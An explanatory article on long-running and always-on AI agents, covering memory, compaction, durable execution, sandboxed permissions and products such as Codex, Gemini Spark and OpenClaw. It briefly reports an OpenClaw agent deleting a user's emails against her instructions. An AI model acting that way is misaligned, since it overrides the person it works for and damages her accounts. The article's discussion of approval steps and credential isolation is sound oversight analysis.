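# The shift to long-running and always-on AI agents

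## What makes an AI agent long-running or always-on?

Long-running and always-on agents are AI systems that keep working without a person prompting each step. They grew out of chatbots, which in their simplest form reply to a message and keep nothing. The language model in a chatbot does not remember the conversation. It appears to because ordinary software sends it the earlier messages with each new one. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave developers a way to send a conversation once and then send only the additions. Anthropic stores the record in that case, still outside the model.

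### From chatbot to agent

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. If a user says that a website is slow, a chatbot will list likely causes, while an agent with the right tools runs a speed test, reads the result, edits the file that seems at fault and runs the test again. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reduces the loop to four moves: infer a next step, use a tool, observe the result, and choose the following step based on it.

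The model only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, has to carry out actions such as running tests and editing files. The harness also calls the model in a loop, supplies its tools and stores files. Even a minimal harness sets the model's standing instructions, which actions it can take, how it receives results and when it stops. Harnesses for serious use add memory stores, spending limits, human approval steps and crash recovery. Some of these features compensate for the model's weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026), harnesses embody assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and those assumptions become outdated as models improve.

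How long an agent can usefully work depends on the whole system. Zhu and Cai write this system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment in which the agent acts, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Changing the harness alone can change how long the agent can usefully work.

An agent works within a session, a transcript of messages and tool calls. On a long job, the session can grow much longer than the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. When the window is nearly full, the harness can use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary so that work can continue.

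A turn starts with a human message and ends when the agent stops. A run starts with any event that wakes the agent, such as a message, a timer or an incoming email, and lasts until the agent stops. In Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, each run takes place inside a session, and before going back to sleep, the agent saves information about what happened. One job can take many sessions. In a tutorial on scientific computing, Anthropic describes a project in which Claude worked across roughly 2,000 sessions to build a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions.

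Two common product labels are "background agent" and "scheduled agent." A background agent works on an assigned task while the user does something else. A scheduled agent starts on a timer rather than in response to a message. Neither label specifies how long the agent works or what it keeps afterwards.

### Run time, task horizon and durable state

People who call an agent "long-running" may have any of three quantities in mind.

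Run time is how long the agent itself works, by the clock.

A model's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The research organisation METR publishes the best-known estimates, based on tests on software tasks with known or estimated human completion times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, not how long it takes the model.

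Durable state is anything that outlasts a run and can affect a later one, such as memories, files, open commitments and permissions.

According to METR, the task horizon measures how difficult a task is, though readers often mistake it for how long an agent runs. METR says an agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person, because it takes fewer actions, looks up less and often writes working code in one go. In a METR (2026) note on the measure's limits, one of the original study's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

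Three hypothetical agents show how far the quantities can diverge. A rent checker compares a landlord's bank statement with the tenants' due dates each night and updates its notes. An invoice sorter files 6,000 scanned invoices, and a bug fixer finds a fault in a payroll program. Operators wipe the sorter and the fixer after each finishes its task.

| Agent | Run time | Time a person would need | State carried into later runs |
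|---|---|---|---|
| Rent checker | 3 minutes a night | About 10 minutes a night | Everything it has ever noted |
| Invoice sorter | 10 hours | About a minute per invoice | None |
| Bug fixer | 40 minutes | 8 hours | None |

The invoice sorter runs longest, but its work is easy. The filing would take one person 100 hours, while a hundred clerks could split it up and finish within an hour. METR treats such work as a short task repeated many times, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. Its example of a long task is repairing a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand.

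That is closer to what the bug fixer does, and the bug fixer needs only 40 minutes. Its success still doesn't establish an eight-hour horizon, because a horizon is measured from a model's record over many tasks, and one success might be luck.

The rent checker does simple work and runs very little, but what it does in March depends on what it wrote down in October. If it wrongly recorded that a tenant had moved out, it may ignore that tenant's unpaid rent for months. The other two agents can't make this kind of mistake because none of their notes are kept after the job ends.

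Real systems show the same separation. Anthropic describes Claude Duet, a personal agent it began testing with users in October 2026, as always-on. It sends a morning briefing and can check the user's accounts every few hours, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent*. By contrast, *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia et al., 2026) notes that developers have run agents for tens of hours on a single complex task, while the agents' effective task horizons stayed much shorter. An agent can also keep running without remembering past conversations. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents report what they are doing, provides for a long-lived service with no memory of them.

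Some durable state is useful for only one task. An agent that spends a week on a compiler may keep a progress file and reread it at the start of every session. The file is durable state, but the agent has no use for it once the compiler is done. An agent has cross-task continuity when it carries durable state from one task into later, different tasks. Dou and colleagues similarly distinguish long-horizon tasks from long-lived settings. A long-horizon task has a single objective and ends when the agent resolves it, while a long-lived setting, such as an office with its people, files and habits, spans many objectives and outlasts each of them.

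### Persistence as the test of an always-on agent

The fullest definition comes from Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents that retain state. They define an always-on agent as one whose policy at time t, meaning its way of choosing actions, depends on state accumulated before t, beyond the current prompt or task. They turn this into three conditions that anyone can check against a given system:

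- The agent has a persistent identity across sessions or restarts. The same agent is recoverable after an interruption, and people can hold it to account for what it did before.
- The agent maintains durable state of its own, which it can change and which outlives the interaction that created it. The state may concern users, tasks, tools, policies or other agents.
- The agent can use that state in later action. Notes that it writes and never reads do not count.

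The identity condition raises a puzzle, since an operator can replace the model underneath an agent at any time. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) offers one solution, which is to separate the parts of an agent that persist from the parts an operator can swap. The agent keeps its private memory, a representation of its identity, and a versioned body of code, prompts, tools and policies, while the operator can change the language model, the harness and the host machine. On this view, the rent checker could move to a new model and still be the same agent, with the same notes about its tenants.

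The conditions do not require an agent to run constantly. Ding and colleagues allow for three patterns: agents that run continuously, agents that run on a schedule, and agents that start only when a user opens a session but carry over state from earlier sessions. These patterns raise somewhat different concerns. For continuous and scheduled agents, someone must decide when it is appropriate to act on stored information at all, while for user-started agents, it may be unclear whether state from an earlier session still authorises what the agent is about to do.

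Ding and colleagues make persistence the test because it affects how people establish that an agent is safe. If an agent resets after each task, a designer can examine each task separately and consider the agent well behaved if the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised. When state persists, that check is not enough, because the cause of today's action may lie months back and not appear in today's prompt. A stored credential can keep granting access after the user meant it to expire. The agent can repeat a procedure that worked once in a situation it no longer fits. An old summary can outweigh fresh evidence because the memory system retrieves it more readily. An agent that runs day and night but clears its state between requests doesn't have these problems, and they class it as episodic.

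Under this test, a model that reads a year of messages in one go is not an always-on agent, because someone else supplied the messages and the model retains nothing. A system that looks up answers in a fixed library and never writes to it also fails. A coding agent that remembers a project's conventions and a chat assistant that saves facts about its user both pass.

When an agent's stored state has consequences, Ding and colleagues also require what they call temporal accountability. The agent's records should let someone reconstruct what information it had when it took any past action and why it acted, and its operators should be able to find and repair state that later proves corrupt. Ding and colleagues don't use this requirement to classify systems, and much of the research doesn't meet it. Only 27 of the 435 works in their survey describe any way to undo decisions based on stored state.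 They consider their counts rough estimates from a selected set of works, though they searched specifically for work on this problem.

Ding and colleagues define always-on broadly enough to include a chat assistant that remembers its user's allergies but never acts unprompted. Anthropic requires always-on agents to be both stateful and proactive, though it concedes that such an agent is "not actually 'always on'" and spends most of its time asleep. Dou and colleagues are stricter still, requiring a persistent agent to carry out what they call lifecycle tasks, which maintain the conditions for future work. Long execution and retained memory are not enough if they only serve the task at hand. Correcting a preference that will govern all future reports is a lifecycle task, whoever asks for it, whereas preparing a single report is an ordinary one. Industry usage is looser. Cloudflare, which hosts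 such systems, applies "long-running" in its documentation, *Long-running agents*, to agents that hibernate and wake on demand.

The wider definition is better for assessing risk, because a false or poisoned record can mislead an agent that waits for its user just as it can mislead one that wakes by itself. It is awkward for counting how many always-on agents are in use, since it includes every chatbot with a functioning memory feature. Adoption figures mean little unless the reader knows which definition they use.

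### Six kinds of persistence

"Durable state" covers a credit card authorisation as well as a note about someone's taste in music. Zhu and Cai break persistence into six kinds, and an agent can have some without the others:

- Interaction persistence keeps the conversation going over turns. A user asks for a lasagne recipe, then writes "make it for six", and the assistant adjusts the lasagne.
- Task persistence lets work pause, resume or continue unattended. An agent stops halfway through a tax return because a receipt is missing, and picks it up on Thursday when the receipt arrives.
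- Episodic memory stores observations and reflections from earlier encounters. An agent that is booking a plumber has a note that the last one came two hours late.
- Skill persistence preserves procedures the agent has learned. Having worked out how to export a school's awkward online calendar, the agent saves the script and uses it again next term.
- Environmental persistence belongs to the world outside the agent. A meeting that the agent moved stays moved, and the guests go on replying while the agent sleeps.
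- Authority persistence retains credentials or permission to act after the original interaction. A user lets an agent pay one electricity bill in autumn, and in spring it can still pay from the account.

Research prototypes have shown several of these features separately. In *Generative Agents*, one of the studies Zhu and Cai discuss, 25 simulated characters kept memories, reflected on them and planned their days in a small virtual town. *Voyager*, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, built up a library of reusable skills written as code. Neither system had standing authority over anything outside its virtual world.

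Zhu and Cai treat persistent authority as a different order of risk from other kinds of persistence. An agent with a good memory but no permissions can give bad advice, whereas a scheduled agent with permission to change live systems repeatedly can continue after the rules have changed, the original assumptions have expired or new people have come to depend on the result. Zhu and Cai want such permissions to come with conditions for renewal, a means of revocation, budget limits and audit records. They also want developers to report each kind of persistence separately, since "long-term agent" could describe an agent that stores notes or one that holds bank credentials.

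This critical review of selected work up to the end of August 2026 finds substantially stronger public evidence that agents can complete bounded episodes of work than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months. It could not include what companies have learned privately from their own deployments, and tests of monitoring and unattended work had only begun to appear. An early public trial of a longer duty was Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran an office vending business for a month, managing stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers. *Long-running Agents*, by the software engineer Osmani, reports that the first attempt failed in informative ways and a second phase went much better. A single trial with one small shop is weak evidence that an agent can be trusted to handle someone's rent, bills or correspondence for a year.

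## How does an agent continue after its session ends?

An agent that works for days or comes back every night faces two problems. The first is that its context window fills up and the model can no longer take in everything that has happened, so developers condense the session's history and keep the essentials in files. The second is that the program running the agent stops, perhaps because a server restarts or because nobody wants to pay for an idle computer, so developers record each step in lasting storage and restart the agent from that record.

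### When the context window fills up

Compaction makes room in the context window by discarding text. Anthropic notes that the harness removes the compacted messages, which the agent can recover only if they are stored somewhere else. Suppose an agent spends a morning ruling out the database as the cause of a fault. The summary may keep the conclusion but drop the measurements behind it. If new evidence points back to the database, the agent has to repeat those measurements.

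Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, keeps every event of a session in a log outside the context window. The harness can fetch any part of that log, such as the few events before a particular decision, so the original events are no longer lost when a summary is poor.

Developers have also tried clearing the context window and starting again. *The Agentic Runtime*, by aicentral, recounts an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached the window's limit, so the harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets became unnecessary overhead.

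A full log doesn't help an agent that never looks in the right place, so on long jobs developers also keep a few short files that the agent rereads as it works. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes this method in detail. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, started with an empty project and instructions to build a design tool. Running on the model GPT-5.3-Codex, it worked for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and produced about 30,000 lines of code.

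Four files guided the work:

- The specification lists the goals, the things the tool should not do, the hard constraints and the checks that define "done". It is there so that the agent doesn't build something impressive but wrong.
- The plan divides the job into milestones, each small enough to finish in one pass through the agent's loop. Every milestone has acceptance criteria and commands that test them. The plan also holds notes on past decisions, so that the agent doesn't swing back and forth between two designs.
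- The runbook sets out how to work: follow the plan, keep each change within its scope, run the tests after each milestone and update the documentation.
- The status file shows which milestone is done and which comes next, what the agent decided and why, and which faults remain.

After a compaction, the agent can read the specification to check its goal and the status file to see how far it has got, even if the summary is vague about both.

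The plan includes a stop-and-fix rule. If a milestone's tests fail, the agent must repair the fault before it moves on. Suppose one milestone is saving drawings to disk, and saving silently drops the colours. Without the rule, the agent might build export, version history and replay on top of the broken save function. By the time someone notices the missing colours, there is far more code to search, and compaction may have removed the messages in which the agent wrote the faulty part. The rule makes the agent fix the fault while the relevant code is still in its context window. Tests also guard against errors in the status file, because the agent can rerun them to check a note that says saving works.

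OpenAI's author calls this written project memory the most important technique in the run. That is plausible, but nobody ran the same job without the files for comparison, and OpenAI sells the agent. The author also concedes that the tool wasn't ready for real use. The run does show that one agent could follow a detailed specification for a day, with tests to correct it.

### When the program stops

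Good notes don't determine what happens if the program crashes between two actions. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. The agent collects quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. During those weeks, the agent's process may restart, and messages may arrive late, twice or never.

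Prakash describes a remedy called durable execution. The software records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, it runs the program again from the top but skips any step that already has a recorded result. The ordering agent would reach the line that requests quotes, find the quotes on record and continue without contacting the suppliers again. Replaying recorded results also helps because a language model may choose differently when asked the same question twice. Without its recorded answer, the agent could switch suppliers halfway through after a restart without anyone noticing.

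Whether an agent's data survives the end of a session depends on where the developer stored it. On Cloudflare's platform, saved state, database tables, schedules and checkpoints survive a crash, but variables held in memory, running timers and open network requests are lost. Cloudflare's example agent saves a checkpoint after gathering the materials for a task and another after producing a result. If the platform shuts the agent down between the two, it can resume without gathering the materials again.

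The same method lets an agent stop on purpose. Cloudflare's platform shuts down an idle agent after roughly 70 to 140 seconds. A developer can keep it awake for work that takes minutes, but if the job takes hours or days, Cloudflare recommends starting the job, letting the agent sleep, and waking it when the result arrives.

If an agent crashes after placing an order but before recording it, the record shows an unfinished step and the restarted program orders again. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* raises this danger in an analysis of the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026, in which AI agents had no part. After Microsoft began restoring service, the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online counters closed and reopened them one at a time after checks. An agent that instead retried unfinished work without checking when the connection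 returned could buy the same supplies twice. The analysis proposes letting agents prepare such work but not carry it out until a person has confirmed what already went through.

That rule makes sense for hospital purchases, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that fixes typos overnight. For lower-stakes actions, developers usually attach a unique label to each request so that the receiving system can detect and ignore repeats.

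### Wake, work, save, sleep

Unlike a long job, repeated work doesn't end, so the agent needs a way to start again without a person's help. In Anthropic's guide to always-on agents, an event wakes the agent, which works, saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep. It uses no tokens until the next event.

The guide builds this cycle from an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. For example, suppose a small company has an agent that monitors its software project's dependencies, the packages of other people's code that the project relies on. Each night the agent looks for new versions, tests them and proposes upgrades.

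**The event inbox** is a queue for everything that might wake the agent. The simplest version has a saved list of events, a small program that adds to the list and a worker that takes events from it. If every source called the agent directly instead, the nightly timer and a message from a programmer could arrive together and start two competing runs. Both would read the same notes and might propose the same upgrade, and whichever saved last could overwrite the other's record. If the agent crashed just as an event arrived, the event could be lost.

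A queue prevents the loss of events by keeping each one until a worker has handled it. To prevent competing runs, the system must also let only one run at a time change a given session. AI Engineer (2026), which runs conferences for developers, describes a design that assigns each event to a session and gives each session one active writer.

Duplicates are common at scale. Abnormal AI's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* describes agents that investigate suspicious emails. By the company's own count, its system received about 1.04 million duplicate attempts to start an investigation between 30 August and 28 October 2026, and reused a completed result each time. Many such duplicates arise simply because one email can go to many recipients. Without this reuse, the company would have paid to repeat the same investigations.

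**Timers** wake the agent when nothing else does. A timer that exists only in a running program disappears when the program sleeps, so the dependency agent would go to sleep on Monday and never wake. The schedule must therefore be kept in storage that the platform monitors. Restarts can also create duplicate timers. If the agent schedules its nightly check every time it starts, five restarts could leave it with five checks a night. Cloudflare's example prevents this by marking the schedule so that setting it again has no further effect.

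**Memory** carries information from one run to the next. In the design AI Engineer describes, the harness includes it in the model's input, along with the transcript, session state, rules and tool definitions. Without a memory entry, the dependency agent would propose the same upgrade on Tuesday that its owner rejected on Monday.

Memory also needs upkeep, because old entries can make an agent perform worse. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test in which an agent that could only add to its memory scored 0.21 once facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. In May 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for patterns and tidies the stored memories (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026).

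**Permissions** determine what the agent may do while nobody is watching. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) reports Anthropic's reasoning that a team can't rely on a person to check each step of an unattended agent, so the system has to enforce the limits. In Managed Agents, the agent's code runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system, and passwords and access keys stay outside the sandbox. When the agent makes an approved request, a separate program adds the key to the outgoing request.

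This is important for a dependency agent, which downloads and runs strangers' code every night, because there would be no key in the sandbox for a malicious package to steal. But the protection covers only certain kinds of connection, and Help Net Security advises customers to check any others before the agent goes live. A customer can also restrict the sandbox to a list of permitted hosts. For an agent that repairs broken builds, Anthropic suggests that the list might include only the service that stores the project's code and the registry that supplies its packages. The dependency agent could use the same list. The list only limits where the agent can connect, so the agent could still send a harmful change to a permitted host.

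**The outbox** delivers the agent's messages to people and has the same gap as the ordering agent. According to *recovery and state*, documentation from the software vendor Photon, a worker can crash after the messaging service has accepted a message but before the worker has recorded this. On restart, it sends the message again. If each message keeps the same identifier on every attempt, the service can detect and discard the second copy. Photon also has the worker save its position in the list of messages after each successful send, which prevents most repeats.

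### One agent, two wake-ups

At 2 a.m. on Monday, the stored timer adds an event to the dependency agent's inbox. A worker picks up the event and starts a run. The harness gives the model its instructions, the event and the agent's memory, which contains one rule from the owner, to ask before any major upgrade.

The agent compares the project's packages with the registry and finds two new versions. Version 4.3 of a charting package fixes a security flaw. Version 3.0 of an email package is a major upgrade, so the agent doesn't install it and writes down a question for the owner.

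It then installs the new charting package in its sandbox and runs the project's tests. Two fail because version 4.3 renamed a function. The agent updates the project's code to use the new name, and the tests pass. It uploads the work as proposed change 88, which a person must approve, and puts one message about both packages in the outbox. Finally, it writes a note in memory: "Charting 4.3 proposed as change 88, tests pass, waiting for review. Email 3.0 is a major upgrade, owner asked." The run ends, and the platform deletes the sandbox.

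At eleven on Tuesday, the owner comments on change 88: "Hold this until after our release on the 14th." The code-hosting service sends the comment to the agent's inbox twice, because it didn't receive confirmation the first time. The inbox drops the second copy. (The Tuesday night check failed to start because the registry was down, so this is the agent's second run.)

The model begins with an empty window.

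| From the first run | What became of it | What the second run does |
|---|---|---|
| Note about change 88 | Kept in memory | Reads it, and so can tell what the comment is about |
| Change 88 itself | Kept by the code-hosting service | Fetches its current status |
| Rule about major upgrades | Kept in memory | Reads it again |
| Nightly timer | Kept in the platform's storage | Leaves it running |
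| Test results and release notes | Lost with the session and sandbox | Would have to fetch or produce them again |
| Reason the two tests failed | Lost, since the note omits it | Would have to work it out from the code |

The agent's note lists change 88 as waiting for review, but somebody could have approved it since. So the agent checks the code-hosting service, finds the change still open, and adds to its memory: "Owner wants charting 4.3 held until after the 14th." It then sets a timer for the 15th and stops running.

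On Wednesday night the agent will again find that the project uses an old charting package with a security hole, but it will take no action because of the two notes. If the first run had crashed after uploading change 88 but before writing its note, the next nightly check would have proposed the same upgrade again. To prevent this, a careful developer would have the agent search the open changes for that package and version before creating a new change.

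The example is invented, but nightly dependency upgrades were among the early uses of Claude Code's scheduled runs, according to aicentral. The example leaves out the harder part, which is judging the upgrades well. The agent can propose a bad change even when all five parts work perfectly.

### Codex's unreleased Persistent mode

The dependency agent usually starts on a schedule set by a person or in response to an outside event, and its owner chose its task. OpenAI has been testing a design that would give the model more control over when it runs and what it works on. On 27 August 2026, WIRED reported that it had found code for a "Persistent mode" in the public code of Codex. According to Slashdot's summary, *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), the agent would keep working until someone put it to sleep, create follow-up tasks for itself across sessions, and choose those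 tasks using earlier interactions and its knowledge of the user.

*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI*, an analysis of OpenAI's instructions for the model behind its always-on agent, finds another wake and sleep cycle. While a task is active, the agent checks on it every one to three minutes, and it waits longer between checks if progress is slow. Before each sleep, it saves a checkpoint with the goal, the recent status, the conditions for completion and the time of the next check. This is more modest than the round-the-clock operation described in Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent*.

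Suppose a user asks Codex to fix a test that fails at random. Today, Codex fixes the test, reports the fix and stops. In Persistent mode, it would note that the project's full test suite still has to pass on a remote server and schedule a check for two minutes later. If the suite was still running then, Codex would go back to sleep without messaging the user, because a timed wake-up alone would not justify a message. If the suite had failed, Codex would read the error and decide whether its fix was the cause.

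The analysis sorts background agents by who decides when they run and who chooses their tasks. For an ordinary scheduled agent, a person does both. Some coding agents already set their own pace while working towards a goal that a person has set. In Persistent mode, the model would both decide when to run and find its next task.

OpenAI's instructions limit that freedom. Persistence does not widen what the agent may do, and the agent must ask before changing anything outside the user's own system. Infobae's *OpenAI prepara una IA capaz de trabajar durante horas o días* (2026) adds that follow-up tasks should stay closely related to the work already under way. A model can misread or ignore these written instructions. The software's existing limits on which files the agent can change and which actions need approval are a firmer safeguard, and *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode*, a developer's guide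 to the feature, reports that they stay the same in this mode.

OpenAI confirmed to WIRED that it was testing the feature but said it had no immediate plans to launch it. In 凤凰网科技's *AI开始自己“找活干”？* (2026), a Chinese account of the WIRED article, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's core products, compares the company's public code to a shared playground where staff explore many ideas, so the code is poor evidence of a coming product. The feature appeared only in test versions of Codex, and OpenAI still had it switched off on its servers when the analysis of its instructions came out.

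OpenAI does not appear to have released Persistent mode by late November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* is a page on what a later model brings to Codex, and its short description lists conversation settings, speed options and model availability, but not Persistent mode. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI could offer the mode to a few customers without announcing it there.

### What waiting and working cost

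An agent that waits three weeks for a delivery would be expensive if a server had to wait with it. On an ordinary rented server, Cloudflare points out, an agent that is active 1% of the time still costs as much as one that never rests. With 10,000 such agents, a company would need 10,000 running instances. If the agents sleep between events, only about 100 need to run at any moment:

10,000 agents × 0.01 = 100 agents running at once

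One per cent of a day is a little over 14 minutes, which seems more than the dependency agent needs and far too little for a coding agent in heavy use. Cloudflare chose the figure as an illustration, and it sells hosting on which sleeping agents cost little. The 100 is also an average. If all 10,000 owners scheduled a briefing for nine in the morning, the company would need many more than 100 at nine and hardly any at noon.

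The saving matters more if agents become common, because each one usually serves a single user. In *Project Think*, Pai and Reznykova estimate that if a hundred million office workers each had an assistant, even modest simultaneous use would require tens of millions of sessions. They consider that unsustainable at the current price of a separate server environment for each session. They assume far busier agents than Cloudflare's 1%, at which about one million of those assistants would be running at once.

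Sleeping between checks lowers server costs, but every wake-up still uses tokens, even if the agent finds nothing to do. An agent that checks every one to three minutes wakes 480 to 1,440 times a day, while the dependency agent, which checks nightly, wakes once. An agent in Persistent mode is therefore instructed to rely on existing completion notices where it can. It is also not allowed to end an ongoing monitoring task by itself, so the task's cost has no upper limit unless the user sets a budget or remembers to stop it.

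During active work, tokens can easily cost more than hosting. Anthropic charges eight cents per session-hour for Managed Agents, plus its usual token prices, according to aicentral. At that rate, hosting a session as long as OpenAI's 25-hour run would cost $2. At an average of just one dollar per million, the run's 13 million tokens would add $13.

Cheaper models thus do more than cheaper servers to make long jobs affordable. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one long-horizon coding benchmark, compared with a 40% saving on typical workloads. At a 78% saving, the same budget would pay for about four and a half times as many solved tasks. But cost per solved task can fall either because each attempt is cheaper or because fewer attempts fail, so it doesn't show how much an agent would cost if it woke throughout the day and found that nothing had changed.

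## Which products have moved agents into the background?

Programmers were the first to get background agents. In May 2025 OpenAI released Codex, Google opened its agent Jules to the public, and GitHub, which hosts code for software projects, added a coding agent to its assistant Copilot. Users of all three could describe a bug and leave the agent to fix it. The agent copied the project to a computer in the cloud, edited the code, ran the tests and proposed a change for the user to accept or reject.

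Since then, companies have let timers and outside events start agents, and have given agents access to email, calendars and payment cards as well as code.

### Coding agents that start without a message

OpenAI's Codex left its preview stage on 6 October 2025. Willison, a programmer taking live notes at the company's developer conference, couldn't tell whether the announcement meant the cloud version, the one that runs on the user's own computer, or both. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, had introduced background agents earlier that year. According to *AI Agents' Next Form Factor* (2026), an essay on the move away from chat windows, up to eight of these agents could work at once by October, each in its own copy of the project so they didn't overwrite each other's work.

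A person still had to start each of these jobs. In February 2026 OpenAI added Automations to Codex. These start on a timer and put their results in an inbox for the user to sort through. Anthropic followed in April with Claude Code Routines, which run in the cloud. A routine can start on a schedule, when another program requests it, or when something happens on GitHub, such as a colleague proposing a change. One of the essay's examples is a routine that reviews code at 3 a.m. every day.

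Also in April, OpenAI let Codex schedule future work for itself and wake up to continue a task over several days or weeks, according to TechRadar's *Codex can now operate your computer alongside you*. The agent can spend very little of that time running. If it wakes for five minutes on each of ten days, it runs for 50 minutes in total, though its user may well say that it worked for ten days.

The same update included a preview of memory, which let Codex carry a user's preferences, corrections, and information that had taken time to gather into later tasks. Codex could also suggest what to work on next. OpenAI said more than 3 million developers were using Codex every week, but that figure covers all uses of the product, including requests that a person types and waits for.

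In May OpenAI added a goal mode, in which Codex keeps working towards an objective the user has set instead of stopping after each reply. The unreleased Persistent mode would let Codex find its own follow-up tasks.

### OpenClaw and the personal agent

OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, became popular in late January 2026. A user installs it on their own computer, connects accounts such as email, and sends it instructions through a chat app. It can wake on a timer and keeps its notes as files on that computer, so it meets Ding and colleagues' conditions for an always-on agent.

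The owner has to keep the computer running and secure, and mistakes can affect real accounts. One user's OpenClaw agent deleted emails from her inbox against her instructions. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an essay by Theodor Dimache, reports that early security flaws in OpenClaw led the chipmaker Nvidia and others to build guardrails for it. It also calls OpenClaw the reference design for this kind of agent. An AI-generated summary is poor evidence of influence, but the commercial agents that followed do resemble OpenClaw. They also have a computer to work on, access to the user's accounts and ways to start without a prompt, and some can spend money. The main difference is that the maker supplies the computer.

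### Google sells background agents to subscribers

Google announced Daily Brief and Gemini Spark, which it calls a "24/7 personal AI agent", at its developer conference in May 2026. According to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help*, Daily Brief collects urgent emails and upcoming events into a short summary and suggests next steps. Spark also carries out tasks.

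Spark reached American subscribers to AI Ultra, an expensive Google plan, about a week later. jetstream.blog's *Gemini Spark Rolls Out to All Google AI Ultra Members* (2026) dates the rollout to 29 May, while *AI Agents' Next Form Factor* puts it on 1 June. Spark runs on Google's computers, so closing the laptop doesn't stop it. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolls out to Google AI Ultra in the US*, it has a remote computer for running code and a remote browser that can add items to a shopping cart. It can also use the user's location and websites where the user is signed in.

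*AI Agents' Next Form Factor* compares Spark with Manus, an earlier agent that also works in the cloud and across several apps. Manus starts only when its user opens it and assigns a task, so it cannot react to an email that arrives overnight. Spark can start from an instruction, a schedule or a user-defined workflow (Kumari, 2026). For example, a user might tell it to send the team a summary of last week's emails every Monday. Google also requires Spark to get approval before it sends email or spends money, so someone may still have to approve the Monday summary.

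Over the summer Google opened Spark to cheaper plans and more countries. In the United States it now costs $19.99 a month on the AI Pro plan, down from $99.99 on Ultra, according to APH Networks' *Google's Gemini Spark Agentic AI Assistant Now Rolling Out to More Users* (2026), which relays a PCMag report. Pro subscribers in Australia began to get it after 29 July, as Google announced in *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026). Google's documentation listed Spark as unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria.

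Google also added what it calls information agents to Search. They monitor the web and report what they find without the user entering a new query. *Google Ships Always-On Agents Into Search* (Park, 2026) says Ultra subscribers got them on 12 June, earlier than the July date usually given. Both that date and the article's claim that these agents are part of Spark are uncertain, because Forkast, which published the article, lists Park as one of its "minds", apparently an AI writer.

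### Scheduled work in ChatGPT, Amazon Quick and Snowflake

OpenAI had already tried a general-purpose agent in 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes a system that could browse websites on its own virtual computer and asked permission before consequential actions. Users had to switch it on and give it a task. OpenAI has since withdrawn it, and the *ChatGPT agent* help page directs people to ChatGPT Work instead.

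OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026, according to its *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes. It produces documents, spreadsheets and other finished work, and it can run a task once, repeat it on a schedule or monitor something for changes. The same day, OpenAI announced that its Atlas web browser would stop working on 9 August because the company was moving the browser's agent features into ChatGPT and Codex.

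On 25 August OpenAI began letting outside events start ChatGPT tasks. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (OpenAI, 2026) lists triggers including a new Gmail message, a message in a Slack channel and activity on a proposed code change on GitHub. A subscriber could, for example, have ChatGPT draft next steps whenever a client sends feedback. The task pauses if it reaches an action that needs approval. Free users cannot use event triggers and can have only three active scheduled tasks, each running at most once a day.

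The August update also let ChatGPT Work use websites that require a login. The user types the password, and the model never sees it. The browser may stay signed in for later tasks, which is a small example of what Zhu and Cai call authority persistence. OpenAI has the agent ask before it completes a reservation or payment, and users can delete the stored browser data.

Companies that sell software to businesses made similar changes. On 9 September, Amazon Web Services (AWS) moved the scheduled tasks and monitoring agents in its workplace assistant, Amazon Quick, into the cloud. AWS's *Amazon Quick adds always-on agents, a sharper feed, and enterprise controls* (2026) says that they deliver results to a feed even when the user's laptop is closed. Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, released background runs for its Cortex Agents on 30 August. A program can start a run, disconnect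 and reconnect later for the result, but Snowflake's *Cortex Agents asynchronous API (General availability)* (2026) gives a limit of six hours.

### Muse and Dots

Meta announced Muse on 8 September, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported. People message it in its own app or on WhatsApp. It can fill in forms, book travel or negotiate a bill, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse also makes suggestions unprompted. For example, it can turn a recipe video that a user saved on Instagram into a shopping list for a dinner party they are planning, and take account of the guests' dietary restrictions even if the user mentioned them only once.

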